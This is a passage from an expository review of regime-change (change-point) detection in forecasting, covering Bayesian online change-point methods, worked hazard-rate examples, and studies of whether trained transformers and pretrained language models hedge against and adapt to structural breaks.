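# Whether language models can detect and adapt to regime changes in forecasting

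## What a regime change is and how an ideal forecaster would handle one

In forecasting, a regime change, which economists also call a structural break, occurs when one data-generating process replaces another. A regime is a period when the data come from a single process with fixed parameters, and the change point is the time step at which the next regime begins. Familiar examples are the onset of a pandemic and the end of a recession. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an investor trying to judge whether the market for electric cars has taken off. Forecasters often get no notice that their past data have lost their value, and the first data from the new regime are few and noisy.

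People now ask language models forecasting questions. These models are neural networks trained mainly on text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). To make a forecast, a model can draw on its training text, which stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and on any data series or account of events the user includes in the prompt. Either source can become outdated. Testing whether a model allows for this possibility, notices when it happens and corrects its forecast requires a standard for comparison. In simple cases, researchers can use probability theory to calculate what an ideal forecaster would conclude from the same data and use that as the standard.

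Forecasters sometimes see a regime change that isn't happening and sometimes miss one that is. Massey and Wu (2005) give an example of each in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chip makers move resources to an X-ray-based manufacturing method, took this for a lasting shift in the technology, and did the same. The shift did not happen. A decade earlier, Schwinn, an American bicycle maker, had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, and it lost its dominance of the market. Massey and Wu rightly urge caution with these examples, because hindsight shows how each bet turned out but not whether it was the better one given the evidence at the time.

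### Level, spread, trend and drift

*Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi et al., 2019) describes a friend who travels from her office to a coffee shop every day, crossing a river on the way. Her arrival time varies with traffic and workload, but its average stays the same, so the arrivals belong to one regime. Then a new bridge opens, and she starts arriving earlier because she no longer needs a detour. The opening of the bridge is the change point. An observer who doesn't know about the bridge can still infer from the arrival times alone that something has changed.

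The bridge changes the level of the series. The average moves, say from 5:30 to 5:15, and the scatter around it stays the same. The spread would change if the old bridge became a drawbridge that opened for ships at odd hours. The average might stay near 5:30 while single arrivals ranged far more widely, so a forecaster who tracked only the average would miss the change and give ranges that were too narrow. For a change in trend, suppose a growing workload had made the friend arrive one minute later each week, until her firm hired help and the growth stopped. The old forecast is still right on the day of that change, and its error then grows by a minute a week, which makes a change in trend hard to see early. The steady trend before it was not a regime change, because the slope is one of the regime's fixed parameters.

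Gradual drift is slow, continuous change in the process with no single change point, as when traffic gets a little heavier every month and the walk across town takes longer. Researchers who study data streams use "concept drift" for any change over time in the process behind the data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls the continuous kind "incremental" and reserves "gradual" for a transition in which observations from an old and a new process alternate until the new one takes over. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) treats "incremental" and "gradual" as synonyms.

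Distribution shift, the widest of these terms, means any difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it must now forecast, so it covers both the new bridge and the thickening traffic. Some papers use the term more narrowly. *CaDrift* (2026), for example, uses it only for a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. Ordinary machine learning assumes that one process produces the data throughout training, testing and use, so that no distribution shift of any kind occurs.

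### Three kinds of network

In-context learning is when a network adjusts its predictions to examples in the prompt while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. For example, if a user pastes forty arrival times into a prompt and the network's guess for the next one is near their average, the network has learned in context. A regime change makes this harder because some of the examples in the prompt become obsolete. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* that nearly all theory of in-context learning assumes the examples in a prompt come from a single task.

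Experiments use three kinds of network, and results for one do not carry over to the others. A language model is trained on text, including text about events such as recessions, and can use a warning written in plain words, but it was not trained mainly to continue series of numbers. A time-series foundation model is not a language model; it is pretrained on many numerical series and forecasts new ones without refitting. A small transformer trained for one task has the same type of architecture as most language models, but its training data consists only of artificial sequences. Dudley and colleagues trained such networks on sequences of thirty data pairs, each with a change point somewhere between the tenth and the twentieth pair, so the networks could learn when changes come and what they look like. Success in this setting would show what the architecture can do, but not what a model learns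 from text.

### The ideal forecaster, step by step

The usual standard of comparison is Bayesian online change-point detection. Most later work follows the version in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007). "Online" means that the method processes data as they arrive, without looking ahead. Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate a forecaster of this type.

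The method estimates the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change point. If the run length were known, a forecaster could discard all older data and forecast from the rest. Because it is unknown, the method assigns a probability to every possible run length and updates these probabilities after each observation. It also needs a hazard rate H, the probability that a change happens at a given step. H may depend on how long the regime has lasted. At age τ, it equals the probability that a regime lasts exactly τ steps divided by the probability that it lasts at least τ steps. If the chance of a change does not depend on the regime's age, H is constant and equals 1/λ, where λ is the average length of a regime.

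1. Before the first observation, put all the probability on a run length of zero if a regime begins there, as at the start of a game. If the record begins in midstream, spread the probability over many run lengths.
2. When an observation arrives, calculate for every run length r how probable that observation was in the light of the last r observations alone. Call the result π(r).
3. Let each run grow. The new weight of run length r + 1 is the old weight of r, times π(r), times 1 − H.
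4. Allow for a change. The new weight of run length zero is the sum, over all r, of the old weight of r, times π(r), times H.
5. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
6. Add the observation to the running totals that summarise each run, make a forecast, and return to step 2.

The forecast in step 6 is an average over everything the method still considers possible:

P(next observation | all data) = Σ P(next observation | last r observations) × P(r | all data), with the sum over all r.

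This is an instance of Bayesian model averaging, which averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability (its probability given the data). When the data suggest a change, weight shifts from predictions based on long runs to predictions based on short ones, without requiring a decision that a change has happened.

Step 4 shows why some detection delay (the number of observations between a change point and its recognition) is unavoidable. With a constant hazard rate, the probability of run length zero is exactly H after every observation, however strange the observation was. Evidence of a change appears only afterwards, as short runs gain probability relative to long ones. On the first day of the new bridge, an arrival at 5:15 is very improbable under the long run of 5:30 arrivals. The run that has just begun has no data, so its prediction is spread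 over a wider range of times and gives 5:15 a higher probability. The new run therefore becomes more probable, and its probability rises further on each following day that the friend comes early.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on three real series. In 4,050 magnetic measurements from the drilling of a well, the level changes, with jumps marking layers of rock. In the daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, the spread changes. In the dates of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, the rate of disasters changes, which shows up as a new level in the weekly counts and a new slope in the running total. On the well data, the probable run length fell to zero where the level jumped, and the forecast's margin of error widened immediately afterwards, which is appropriate when little relevant data is left. These results demonstrate the method more than they test it, because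 Adams and MacKay mark events such as the 1973 oil embargo and the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887 on their plots and leave the reader to judge the match by eye.

Methods that need less computation discard old data at a fixed rate. A sliding window uses only the last W observations, and a fading average multiplies the weight of old data by a constant α at every step. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that the window contains no data from the old regime exactly W steps after an abrupt change, while the fading average still gives the old regime a share of αⁿ after n new observations. Both discard good data just as fast when the regime hasn't changed. The run-length method instead keeps a long memory while the regime is stable and drops it when the evidence points to a change.

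### A rate that may jump from 0.2 to 0.8

A small example shows how the hazard rate governs the speed of revision. An event occurs with probability 0.2 at each step, and this probability may jump once, permanently, to 0.8. The event is four times as probable after the jump as before it (0.8 / 0.2), so each occurrence multiplies the odds that the jump has happened by 4. Each step without the event divides those odds by 4. Massey and Wu used problems of this form, with coloured balls drawn from two urns, to study human judgment.

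If a forecaster was sure of the old rate until just before a run of successes, and considers only the possibility that the rate changed at that point, the odds of a change start at H / (1 − H), where H is the hazard rate. For a hazard rate of 0.02, the starting odds are 0.0204. Three successes multiply them by 64, giving odds of 1.31, or a probability of 57%.

| Successes in a row | Probability of a change, hazard rate 0.02 | Probability of a change, hazard rate 0.001 |
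|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 25% | 2% |
| 3 | 57% | 6% |
| 4 | 84% | 20% |
| 5 | 95% | 51% |

The full calculation also counts changes that came partway through the run. Massey and Wu's rule for this adds H to the old odds, divides by 1 − H, and multiplies by 4 for a success. Three successes at a hazard rate of 0.02 give 64% instead of 57%, and five at 0.001 give 58% instead of 51%. The simpler sum is a little too low, but the contrast between the columns remains.

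Two forecasters who see the same three successes should therefore end up far apart, one at 57% and the other at 6%. Counting cases shows why the second figure is so low. With a hazard rate of 0.001, there is about one change in a thousand steps. A thousand steps at the old rate also contain about eight runs of three successes by luck (1,000 × 0.2³), while the probability of such a run right after the real change is 0.8³, or about a half. Lucky runs therefore outnumber genuine ones by about sixteen to one, and a forecaster who inferred a change from every run would nearly always be wrong. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) also concludes, from a model in which the state can switch back and forth, that the ideal observer adapts slowly after a change when changes are rare.

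Liakoni and colleagues give a formula for the case in which each new regime is drawn independently of the last. After each observation, the ideal forecaster mixes two beliefs, one based on all the evidence so far and one based on the new observation alone. The second belief receives the weight mS / (1 + mS), where m is H / (1 − H), H is the hazard rate, and S is the surprise, meaning how many times more probable the observation was under a fresh start than under the current belief. For an observation with S = 10, that weight is 17% at a hazard rate of 0.02 and 1% at 0.001. Slow adjustment by a language model is therefore an error only relative to a stated hazard rate. An experiment that doesn't specify the rate cannot distinguish a model that is appropriately cautious from one that fails to detect the change.

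People adjust too little for how often changes occur and how noisy the signals are. Wang and colleagues told thirty participants the hazard rate and the make-up of the urns, then asked them after every ball how likely it was that the urn had changed. On average, their answers fitted a hazard rate of 0.037 when the true rate was 0.01, and 0.065 when it was 0.10, so they treated a tenfold difference as less than twofold. Participants overreacted when signals were noisy and changes rare, and underreacted when signals were clear and changes common. Massey and Wu had found the same pattern two decades earlier and named it system neglect.

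A hazard rate above zero also makes forecasts less accurate while the old regime lasts. At a hazard rate of 0.02, even a forecaster who is certain that the event rate is still 0.2 must forecast the next event at 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 21.2%, which is slightly too high as long as nothing changes. Giving some weight to a possible change before there is any evidence of one is called hedging. Dudley and colleagues saw its effect in their small transformers, whose errors before the change were larger when the models were not given its exact time. A hazard rate of zero would avoid this error but cause a worse one, because zero odds multiplied by 4 remain zero after any number of successes, and the forecaster would never recognize a change.

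The forecaster in these calculations is ideal only for the problem as stated. It is given the hazard rate and, in the urn problem, both regimes. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate these from the same data it uses to make forecasts, and two forecasters may reasonably disagree about how often regimes change.

### Outliers, delay and false alarms

One arrival at 5:15 may mean that a bridge has opened, or that the friend got a lift. Both explanations can fit the data equally well that day. The forecaster should give the surprising observation great weight after a break, because the older ones no longer apply, but almost none after a one-off outlier. He needs later observations to distinguish the two, unless he already knows which kind of surprise is common.

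Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, tested whether people use such knowledge. Players of a video game placed a shield on a circle to block balls from a hidden cannon. In some blocks of trials, the cannon's aim stayed fixed for a while and then jumped to a random new direction. In others, the aim drifted slowly, and occasionally a stray ball landed anywhere on the circle. Players learned more from surprising balls in the blocks with change points and less from them in the blocks with strays, as in the ideal model, though individuals differed considerably.

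Statistical methods can fail where these players succeeded. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) reports that many traditional methods infer extra change points to fit outliers, and shows that a method withstands arbitrarily extreme outliers only if it limits how much one observation can count against a hypothesis. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) reports that the Bayesian method has the same weakness and offers a version that resists outliers. These errors occur when the model of the data doesn't allow for outliers, because a new regime is then the best available explanation for an extreme observation.

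Waiting for more data settles the question but delays the response. This trade-off is clear when a forecaster must raise an alarm rather than just shift weights. The classic rule, CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change, resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold. In the example of the jumping rate, each success adds one point and each failure subtracts one. With a threshold of three points, a false alarm occurs about every 135 observations on average under the old rate, and the average delay in detecting a real change is about 4.5 observations if the score was zero when the change came. Raising the threshold to five points increases the average interval between false alarms to about 2,265 observations and the average delay to about 7.8.

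No setting eliminates both false alarms and delay. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) observes that if false alarms did not matter, the best rule would be to declare a change at the first observation. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that even with a fixed limit on false alarms, no rule gives the shortest delay for every possible change point, so theorists often compare rules by their worst-case delay. Small changes also take longer to detect. If the rate moved from 0.4 to 0.6, each success would multiply the odds of a change by only 1.5. At a hazard rate of 0.02, it would then take ten successes in a row, rather than the earlier three, to make a change more probable than not.

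### Four abilities

The question whether a forecaster "handles" a regime change runs together four abilities that can come apart.

A forecaster can hedge against a regime change before it happens by giving some probability to a break and using somewhat wider ranges than the current regime alone would justify. A forecaster who does this well may still be slow to notice a particular break.

Recognising a change means assigning it a high probability soon after it happens, and preferably saying when it happened. If an observer is sure after two early arrivals that something is different, they have recognised the change, but they may still have a poor idea of when the friend will come tomorrow.

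Forecasting well after a regime change requires a good estimate of the new regime, which a forecaster can reach without detecting the change. For example, a sliding-window average eventually settles on the new average as old observations drop out of the window. Good forecasts late in a series are therefore weak evidence that a model has detected a change. Detecting a change also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the new regime, so a model that correctly answers "did something change?" may still make a poor next forecast.

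After estimating the probability of a change, a forecaster must still choose how to act. Kilpatrick and colleagues describe an optimal decision-maker as combining a calculation of what is probably true with a policy that turns the result into an action. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) combines the two in an algorithm that computes run-length probabilities from the rewards from past choices and passes them to a rule for choosing the next option. The right policy depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If there is a 57% probability that the bridge has opened, someone who minds keeping his friend waiting should leave home earlier, while someone who hates sitting alone in a coffee shop may reasonably wait another day before doing so.

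## Whether a transformer can be trained to handle a regime change

A programmer can write out the ideal forecaster's rules, but any method a transformer has for dealing with a change must lie in the numerical weights it learns in training. Dudley and colleagues studied this for a narrow problem. Their proof supports the view that a transformer's weights can encode the ideal rules, and their experiments suggest that ordinary training produces a network that forecasts as if it followed them.

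### One change between two linear rules

The problem is a list of pairs. Each pair has an input x, which is itself a list of d numbers, and an output y. Up to the change point n\*, y is a weighted sum of the inputs with coefficients w₁, plus Gaussian noise. After it, the coefficients are w₂:

y = w₁·x + noise, up to and including step n\*

y = w₂·x + noise, after step n\*

The example of the friend who walks to the coffee shop fits this form if x holds the day's traffic and her workload, and y is her arrival time. A new bridge changes how much the traffic affects her arrival time. At step t, the forecaster has all the earlier (x, y) pairs and the new x, and must forecast the new y. Both sets of coefficients are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero.

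Under squared error, the best forecast is an average over the possible dates of the change:

forecast at t = Σ α_k(t) × m_k(t), with the sum over all candidate change points k.

Here m_k is the forecast that uses only the data after step k, and α_k is the posterior probability that the change came at k. The forecaster computes m_k by ridge regression, a least-squares fit that pulls the coefficients towards zero, with a pull that weakens as data accumulate. This is Bayesian model averaging, as in the run-length method, but it makes the simpler assumptions that there is exactly one change and that every candidate date starts out equally probable. All the candidate dates lie before step t, so the formula is valid only if the change has already happened.

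### A construction in four layers

Dudley and colleagues prove that for any error ε above zero, some transformer stays within ε of this average at every step, as long as the inputs and outputs are bounded. They prove it by constructing such a transformer, with one token per pair. In each layer, attention heads bring a weighted mix of information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward network then does calculations on the information at that position. A positional encoding, a set of numbers attached to each token, marks its place in the list.

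1. Each token carries x and y and also their products: the inputs multiplied with one another, xy, and y². In layer 1, a head with equal weights averages these products over all tokens so far. The feed-forward network multiplies the average by the number of tokens, which it gets from the positional encoding, and so recovers a running sum.
2. In layer 2, one head for each candidate k fetches the running sum as it stood at step k, and one more head fetches the latest sum. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the sums for the data after k.
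3. In layers 3 and 4, feed-forward networks turn these sums into a ridge forecast for each candidate and a score for how well that candidate explains the data. They convert the scores into probabilities and output the weighted average.

An example with one input shows why sums are enough. In the table, y is 2x for the first three steps and -x after that.

| Step | x | y | Running sum of x² | Running sum of xy | Running sum of y² |
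|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 11 | 7 | 29 |

The least-squares slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². Over all five steps it is 7/11, or 0.64, which matches neither regime. If the change came after step 3, subtracting the sums up to that step from the totals gives a new slope of (7 − 12)/(11 − 6) = −1, which is correct. If it came after step 2, the same subtraction gives (7 − 10)/(11 − 5) = −0.5. Both candidates fit the steps before the change perfectly. The squared errors after the change, calculated with the sums of y², total 0 for a change after step 3 and 7.5 for a change after step 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the change after step 2 is about 43 times less probable (counting best fits only). With just these two candidates, the weights would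 be 98% and 2%, and the forecast for x = 3 would be −2.97 instead of −3.

The published formula for the weights scores each candidate change point k only on the data after k. It should also include the data before k, because each candidate puts a different set of steps before the change, and so the earlier terms don't cancel as claimed. In the table, a change after step 4 leaves only one later pair, which some slope always fits exactly, so only the bad fit to steps 1 to 4 counts against this candidate. The omission looks easy to correct, since the sums that layer 2 fetches for step k contain what the network needs to score the earlier data too.

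The number of heads grows with the number of candidates because a head's attention weights add up to 1. A head that attended to two positions would return a blend of their sums, and the network could not subtract either sum on its own. The construction needs one head per candidate plus one. A change from step 10 to step 20 has 11 possible positions, so it requires 12 heads. If the change could have come at any earlier step, there are 29 candidates by step 30, which require 30 heads. The space needed at each position also grows in proportion to the number of candidates times d².

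When the positional encoding contains the date of the change, the network doesn't have to compare candidate dates. A single head can attend to only the tokens after the change, and one ridge regression gives the forecast. The number of heads therefore doesn't grow with the number of candidate dates. The proof shows only that these numbers of heads are sufficient, though Dudley and colleagues describe them as required.

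### What the trained networks did

A proof that good weights exist does not show that training will find them, so Dudley and colleagues trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on the 30-pair sequences mentioned earlier. They drew the change points uniformly from steps 10 to 20. In the test, they fixed the change at step 12, so that a model could not do well by assuming the change came in the middle of the range, and averaged the squared error at each step over 5,000 new sequences. They tested four versions of the network, which differed in the information their positional encoding contained.

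| Information about the change | Error before the change | Error at the first step of the new regime | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date, in advance | Lowest | About that of an uninformed guess | Starts at once |
| Exact date, only after the change | Higher | Almost ten times as large | One step later, level with the version above |
| Range of possible dates | Higher | Almost ten times as large | Several more observations |
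| None | Higher | Almost ten times as large | Several more observations |

The errors before the change are the most informative result. All four versions received pairs from one unbroken regime up to step 12, yet the three without advance notice forecast worse than the one with it, because they were hedging against a possible change. This is direct evidence that a trained transformer can allow for a change in advance. The evidence comes only from the experiment, since the theorem's forecaster considers only changes that have already happened.

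The hedge lowers the expected squared error. If change points fall evenly on steps 10 to 20, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the old regime ends at step 10. The new coefficients average zero, so the best forecast under the new regime is zero. The best forecast for step 11 is therefore 10/11 of what the old regime implies, for example 2.0 instead of 2.2. The lower forecast raises the expected squared error by 0.04 if the old regime continues and reduces it by 0.84 if it has ended. Weighted by probability, the increase is 0.036 and the reduction is 0.076. At step 12 the forecaster must also allow for a change that came one step earlier and has left little trace, which reduces accuracy further.

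Poor training is unlikely to explain the worse forecasts before the change, because each network did about as well as an ideal forecaster with the same information. The network given the range of possible dates closely tracked the Bayesian average over the 11 candidate dates, and the network given the date in advance closely matched a ridge regression on data from the current regime only.

The size of the spike after the change is harder to explain. The squared error rose to nearly ten times that of an uninformed guess. If w₁ and w₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, as in the theorem, using the old coefficients in the new regime should only roughly double the error of an uninformed guess. The regimes in the test may have been further apart than the theorem assumes, which would also have made the change easier to detect.

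Old data can stay useful after a change. In one variant, Dudley and colleagues made w₂ equal to −w₁ plus a small random term, so that the new regime nearly mirrors the old one. A forecaster who has learned this relation can flip the signs of the old estimates and forecast well immediately, while one who discards the old pairs has to start again. The transformer that was given the date of the change in advance closely matched a regression that flips the old estimates and then refines them as new pairs arrive. The construction in the proof cannot do this because it treats the two regimes as unrelated, so training produced a better method than the one in the proof. Because the transformer was given the date, this variant does not test whether it can detect a change.

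A further test used dynamical systems, in which each state is a list of numbers and the next state is a matrix times the current one, plus noise. The matrix changes once in each sequence of 40 states. The change came at a step drawn from 15 to 25 in training and always at step 17 in the test, which again used 5,000 sequences. The network has less information here because each observation depends on the one before it and only a few transitions after the change reveal the new matrix. The results were similar to the earlier ones. The transformer matched a regression on the correct segment when it was given the date of the change. Without the date, it needed several extra steps to adapt and tracked a Bayesian average over the 11 possible dates.

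### Where the expectation of change comes from

The label "no information" is misleading. Every training sequence contained exactly one change, always within the same eleven steps, and Dudley and colleagues note that the network could learn this range from training. The network was therefore equivalent in practice to the version that was given the range. They say this about the regression test, but it must also hold for the dynamical systems, because the ideal forecaster that the uninformed network tracked there allowed for a change only on dates within the training range.

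The learned expectation is a hazard rate that depends on the step. It is zero before step 10, then rises from 1/11 at step 10 and 1/10 at step 11 to 1/2 at step 19 and 1 at step 20. A network that had learned this perfectly would be certain at step 21 that a new regime had begun, even if there were no sign of one in the data. It also could not recognise a change at step 5, because no data can raise a probability of zero. Dudley and colleagues report no tests with a change outside the training range or with no change at all, so it is unknown how far their networks have these faults.

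Earlier work explains why training should have this effect. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained several kinds of network on sequences of 256 zeros and ones in which the probability of a one jumps at unannounced times. During training, the network pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. Let ξ be the Bayesian mixture of all the processes that generate the training sequences, each weighted by how often it occurs, and let ρ be any other predictor. Then

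expected penalty of ρ − expected penalty of ξ = KL(ξ‖ρ) ≥ 0,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only if ρ and ξ are identical. Training therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian forecaster whose prior is the training data, including how often changes come there and when. It gets all the way only if the network can represent that forecaster and training converges.

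Genewein and colleagues tested transformers on patterns of switching for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian forecast. In one pattern, a switch comes at the midpoint of the sequence with probability one half, then at the midpoint of each half with the same probability, and so on. Over 10,000 test sequences, the best transformers nearly matched the exact forecast. So did the best LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a memory forward from step to step and have no attention heads. The head counts in the theorem of Dudley and colleagues thus seem to come from their construction, not from change-point problems in general. When all segments had the same length, the networks learned to predict exactly when each switch would come and did as well as a forecaster given the true switch dates.

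Genewein and colleagues also tested the networks on switching patterns they hadn't been trained on. Among networks trained on the midpoint pattern, those that had come closest to the exact forecaster did worst on segments of random length. On sequences of up to 4,096 steps, sixteen times the training length, every type of network lost accuracy, though none collapsed. These results show that a network can learn a detailed pattern of change from its training data and keep applying it to data that don't follow that pattern.

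Training on varied sequences can make a network more flexible. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM to choose repeatedly between two options whose odds of a reward jumped often in some episodes and seldom in others. The episodes were not labeled by type. After training, with its weights frozen, the network still adapted faster in the volatile episodes, so it was inferring something like the hazard rate from the rewards. However, its training had included both types of episode. In another of the paper's experiments, networks trained on options with linked odds did worse when the odds were not linked.

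Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a related threshold in transformers trained on linear functions. As the training tasks became more diverse, the transformers moved from a solution that worked only within the range of those tasks to one that worked beyond it. The study does not cover change points, but it gives some reason to think that training on widely spread change dates would help.

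### A fixed preference for recent data

A network can adapt to change without detecting it if it gives old examples less weight. Gated linear attention builds this into the architecture. Linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention, keeps a running total of past examples. The gated form multiplies that total by a forgetting factor λ before adding each new example. With λ = 0.9, an example has 35% of its original weight after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. With λ = 1, every example keeps its full weight.

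Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analysed a one-layer network of this type under gradual drift. The coefficients of a linear rule move a little at every step:

w_i = γ w_{i−1} + e_i,

where γ, at most 1, sets how strongly each set of coefficients resembles the last, and e_i is random noise. For γ below 1, they prove that an idealised form of gradient descent, with unlimited training data and a suitable starting point, reaches the best possible weights for a given λ. Dudley and colleagues have no such result about training. The price is a simpler problem, with a single layer, Gaussian data and no change point.

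The best λ is below 1 when the coefficients drift. Qin and colleagues derive approximations for two special cases in which the best λ equals γ, so the memory should be shorter when the past resembles the present less. In general, the best λ also depends on the noise and the number of inputs. In their experiments, which used ten inputs and 100 examples per prompt, an intermediate λ also gave the lowest error.

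Qin and colleagues call this a "learnable recency bias", which is an overstatement because they set λ, a single number, themselves and training adjusts only the other weights. The original mechanism computes a separate gate for each token from the data, so it might be able to drop old examples after a surprise, but they left this out to keep the mathematics manageable. They also report lower errors for the network than for two classical adaptive filters, but they tried many values of λ for the network and gave each filter one setting for all rates of drift.

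Qin and colleagues ran two tests on language, using GPT-2 with its attention replaced. With worked examples in the prompt, the gated version was more accurate than the ungated one at classifying the sentiment of sentences and at judging whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They credit the gain on sentiment to adaptation to changing data. That is doubtful, because the rule for labelling a sentence positive or negative stays the same throughout such a prompt.

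The form of attention also affects performance after abrupt changes. *Local Linear Attention* (2025) compares several forms on data that switch between linear rules, and reports the lowest errors for the mechanism it proposes. The advantage was greatest when the segments between switches were short, so the network had fewer examples from which to learn each rule.

### Choosing among options whose rewards change

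In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option picked. When rewards change over time, the usual measure of performance is dynamic regret, the total reward lost compared with picking the best option of the moment in every round. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer can keep this regret, up to logarithmic factors, within the smaller of

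√(JT) and Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T,

where T is the number of rounds, J the number of regimes, and Δ the total amount by which the rewards move. Leaving out constants, the first expression comes to 141 for 10,000 rounds with one change, and to 1,000 with 99 changes. No method can guarantee a better rate of growth.

The transformer in the proof is trained on records of play, labelled with the choices of a good bandit algorithm, and learns to reproduce those choices. Chen and colleagues show that a transformer can approximate the two operations such algorithms use to cope with change. The first restricts the algorithm to recent data, in windows of several lengths. The second tests whether rewards still look as expected and clears the memory if they don't. This second operation is a form of change-point detection, so the network, unlike one with a fixed forgetting factor, can keep a long memory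 while the regime lasts.

The guarantee holds only if a transformer is able to imitate the algorithm almost exactly, with an error of no more than 1/T³, and the number of training records grows as T³ log T. For T = 200 rounds, that is about 42 million records, times an unknown constant. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 records for each training environment in their experiments, so the guarantee probably doesn't explain their results.

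Those results are still encouraging because some tests went beyond the training range. In one experiment the rewards followed a cosine wave, so the best option periodically became the worst. The training waves had periods of 200, 100, 67 and 50 rounds. The test waves had periods of about 56 rounds and about 40 rounds, the second of which was faster than any in training. The transformer's regret was comparable to that of the standard algorithms, and sometimes lower, even when those algorithms had the window and restart operations added. But a cosine wave is smooth and regular, so the test is weak evidence of how the transformer would handle sudden jumps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only two algorithms and their variants, on one kind of bandit problem.

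### From small transformers to language models

These results show that small transformers can learn to hedge, to detect a change within a few observations, and to weigh old data against new. If a language model fails to adapt to a regime change, the transformer architecture itself is therefore unlikely to be the reason, though the model may not have learned to do these things.

The theorem of Dudley and colleagues covers one change between two linear rules. They expect that several changes would need a deeper or wider network, and they leave non-linear tasks as an open question. The experiments of Genewein and colleagues suggest that several changes may be less of a problem, though only for sequences of zeros and ones. Dudley and colleagues' construction also starts from tokens that already contain the products of the inputs and outputs, whereas a language model receives numbers as pieces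 of text and would have to compute such quantities itself. Dudley and colleagues cite their forecasts of diseases and financial series as a sign that the approach also works on messier data, but for those forecasts they gave a pretrained model the dates of the changes.

The difference in training data matters more. Chen and colleagues argue that modern language models are large enough, and see enough data, to meet the conditions of their theorem. But the theorem requires records labelled with a bandit algorithm's choices, and even a large volume of general text contains few of those. Every small transformer described here trained on sequences built for its task, and nearly all of those sequences contained changes.

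Language models may also learn to handle regime changes, because they train by minimising the logarithmic penalty on the next token, as the networks of Genewein and colleagues do, and documents often change topic without warning. Genewein and colleagues chose their problem partly for this resemblance. By their reasoning, a language model should come to expect changes about as often as they occur in its training text. This may help when an article moves from one subject to another, but it may hurt forecasts of weekly sales if the columns of figures in the training text came mostly from stable periods, or mostly from articles about crashes. Researchers can calculate the right hazard rate for the small transformers from the procedure that generated their training sequences. No such procedure exists for a language model, so researchers have to use its forecasts to infer the rate it has learned.

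## Whether pretrained language models represent change in the numbers they read

Researchers can infer what a language model has learned about change by giving it a long list of numbers, changing the process that generates them partway through, and examining its forecasts. The models in these experiments learned from ordinary text and got no further training for the task.

A model might represent the current distribution, doubt after a surprise, or the chance of a future change. For example, someone who watches the friend walk to the coffee shop may think that she arrives at about 5:15, give or take five minutes, which is the current distribution. After one very odd arrival, he may be in doubt, thinking that something has gone wrong and having no idea when she will arrive tomorrow. On a day when nothing odd has happened, he may still think that routes across the river change every year or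 so, which is an estimate of the chance of a future change.

A model can represent the current distribution without representing the other two. *The geometry of nonergodic composition* describes texts whose source, such as a Reddit user or an instruction manual, stays the same throughout, so each further word reveals more about the source. A model trained only on such texts could become very good at identifying the source without learning that it can change midway.

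If a model represents the current distribution, its forecasts should match that distribution during a stable period. If it represents doubt about whether the regime has changed, its forecast should widen after a surprising number. If it represents the chance of a future change, it should put a little extra probability on values far from the current regime, even before any surprise. Dudley and colleagues found this hedging in transformers trained on data with changes. The effect can be very small. Suppose the current regime has a mean of 300 and a spread (standard deviation) of 100, and the first number after a change could be anything from 0 to 999. An ideal forecaster would predict a spread of 100.6 at a hazard rate of 0.001, and 111 at a hazard rate of 0.02. A forecast that matches the current regime almost perfectly is therefore no evidence that a model rules out change.

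### A jump from 300 to 700

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model from Meta, long comma-separated lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. They kept the numbers between 0 and 999 because Llama has a single token for each of these. At every comma, the model assigns a probability to each possible next number, so the researchers could compare its whole forecast with the distribution that produced the data, without asking it anything in words.

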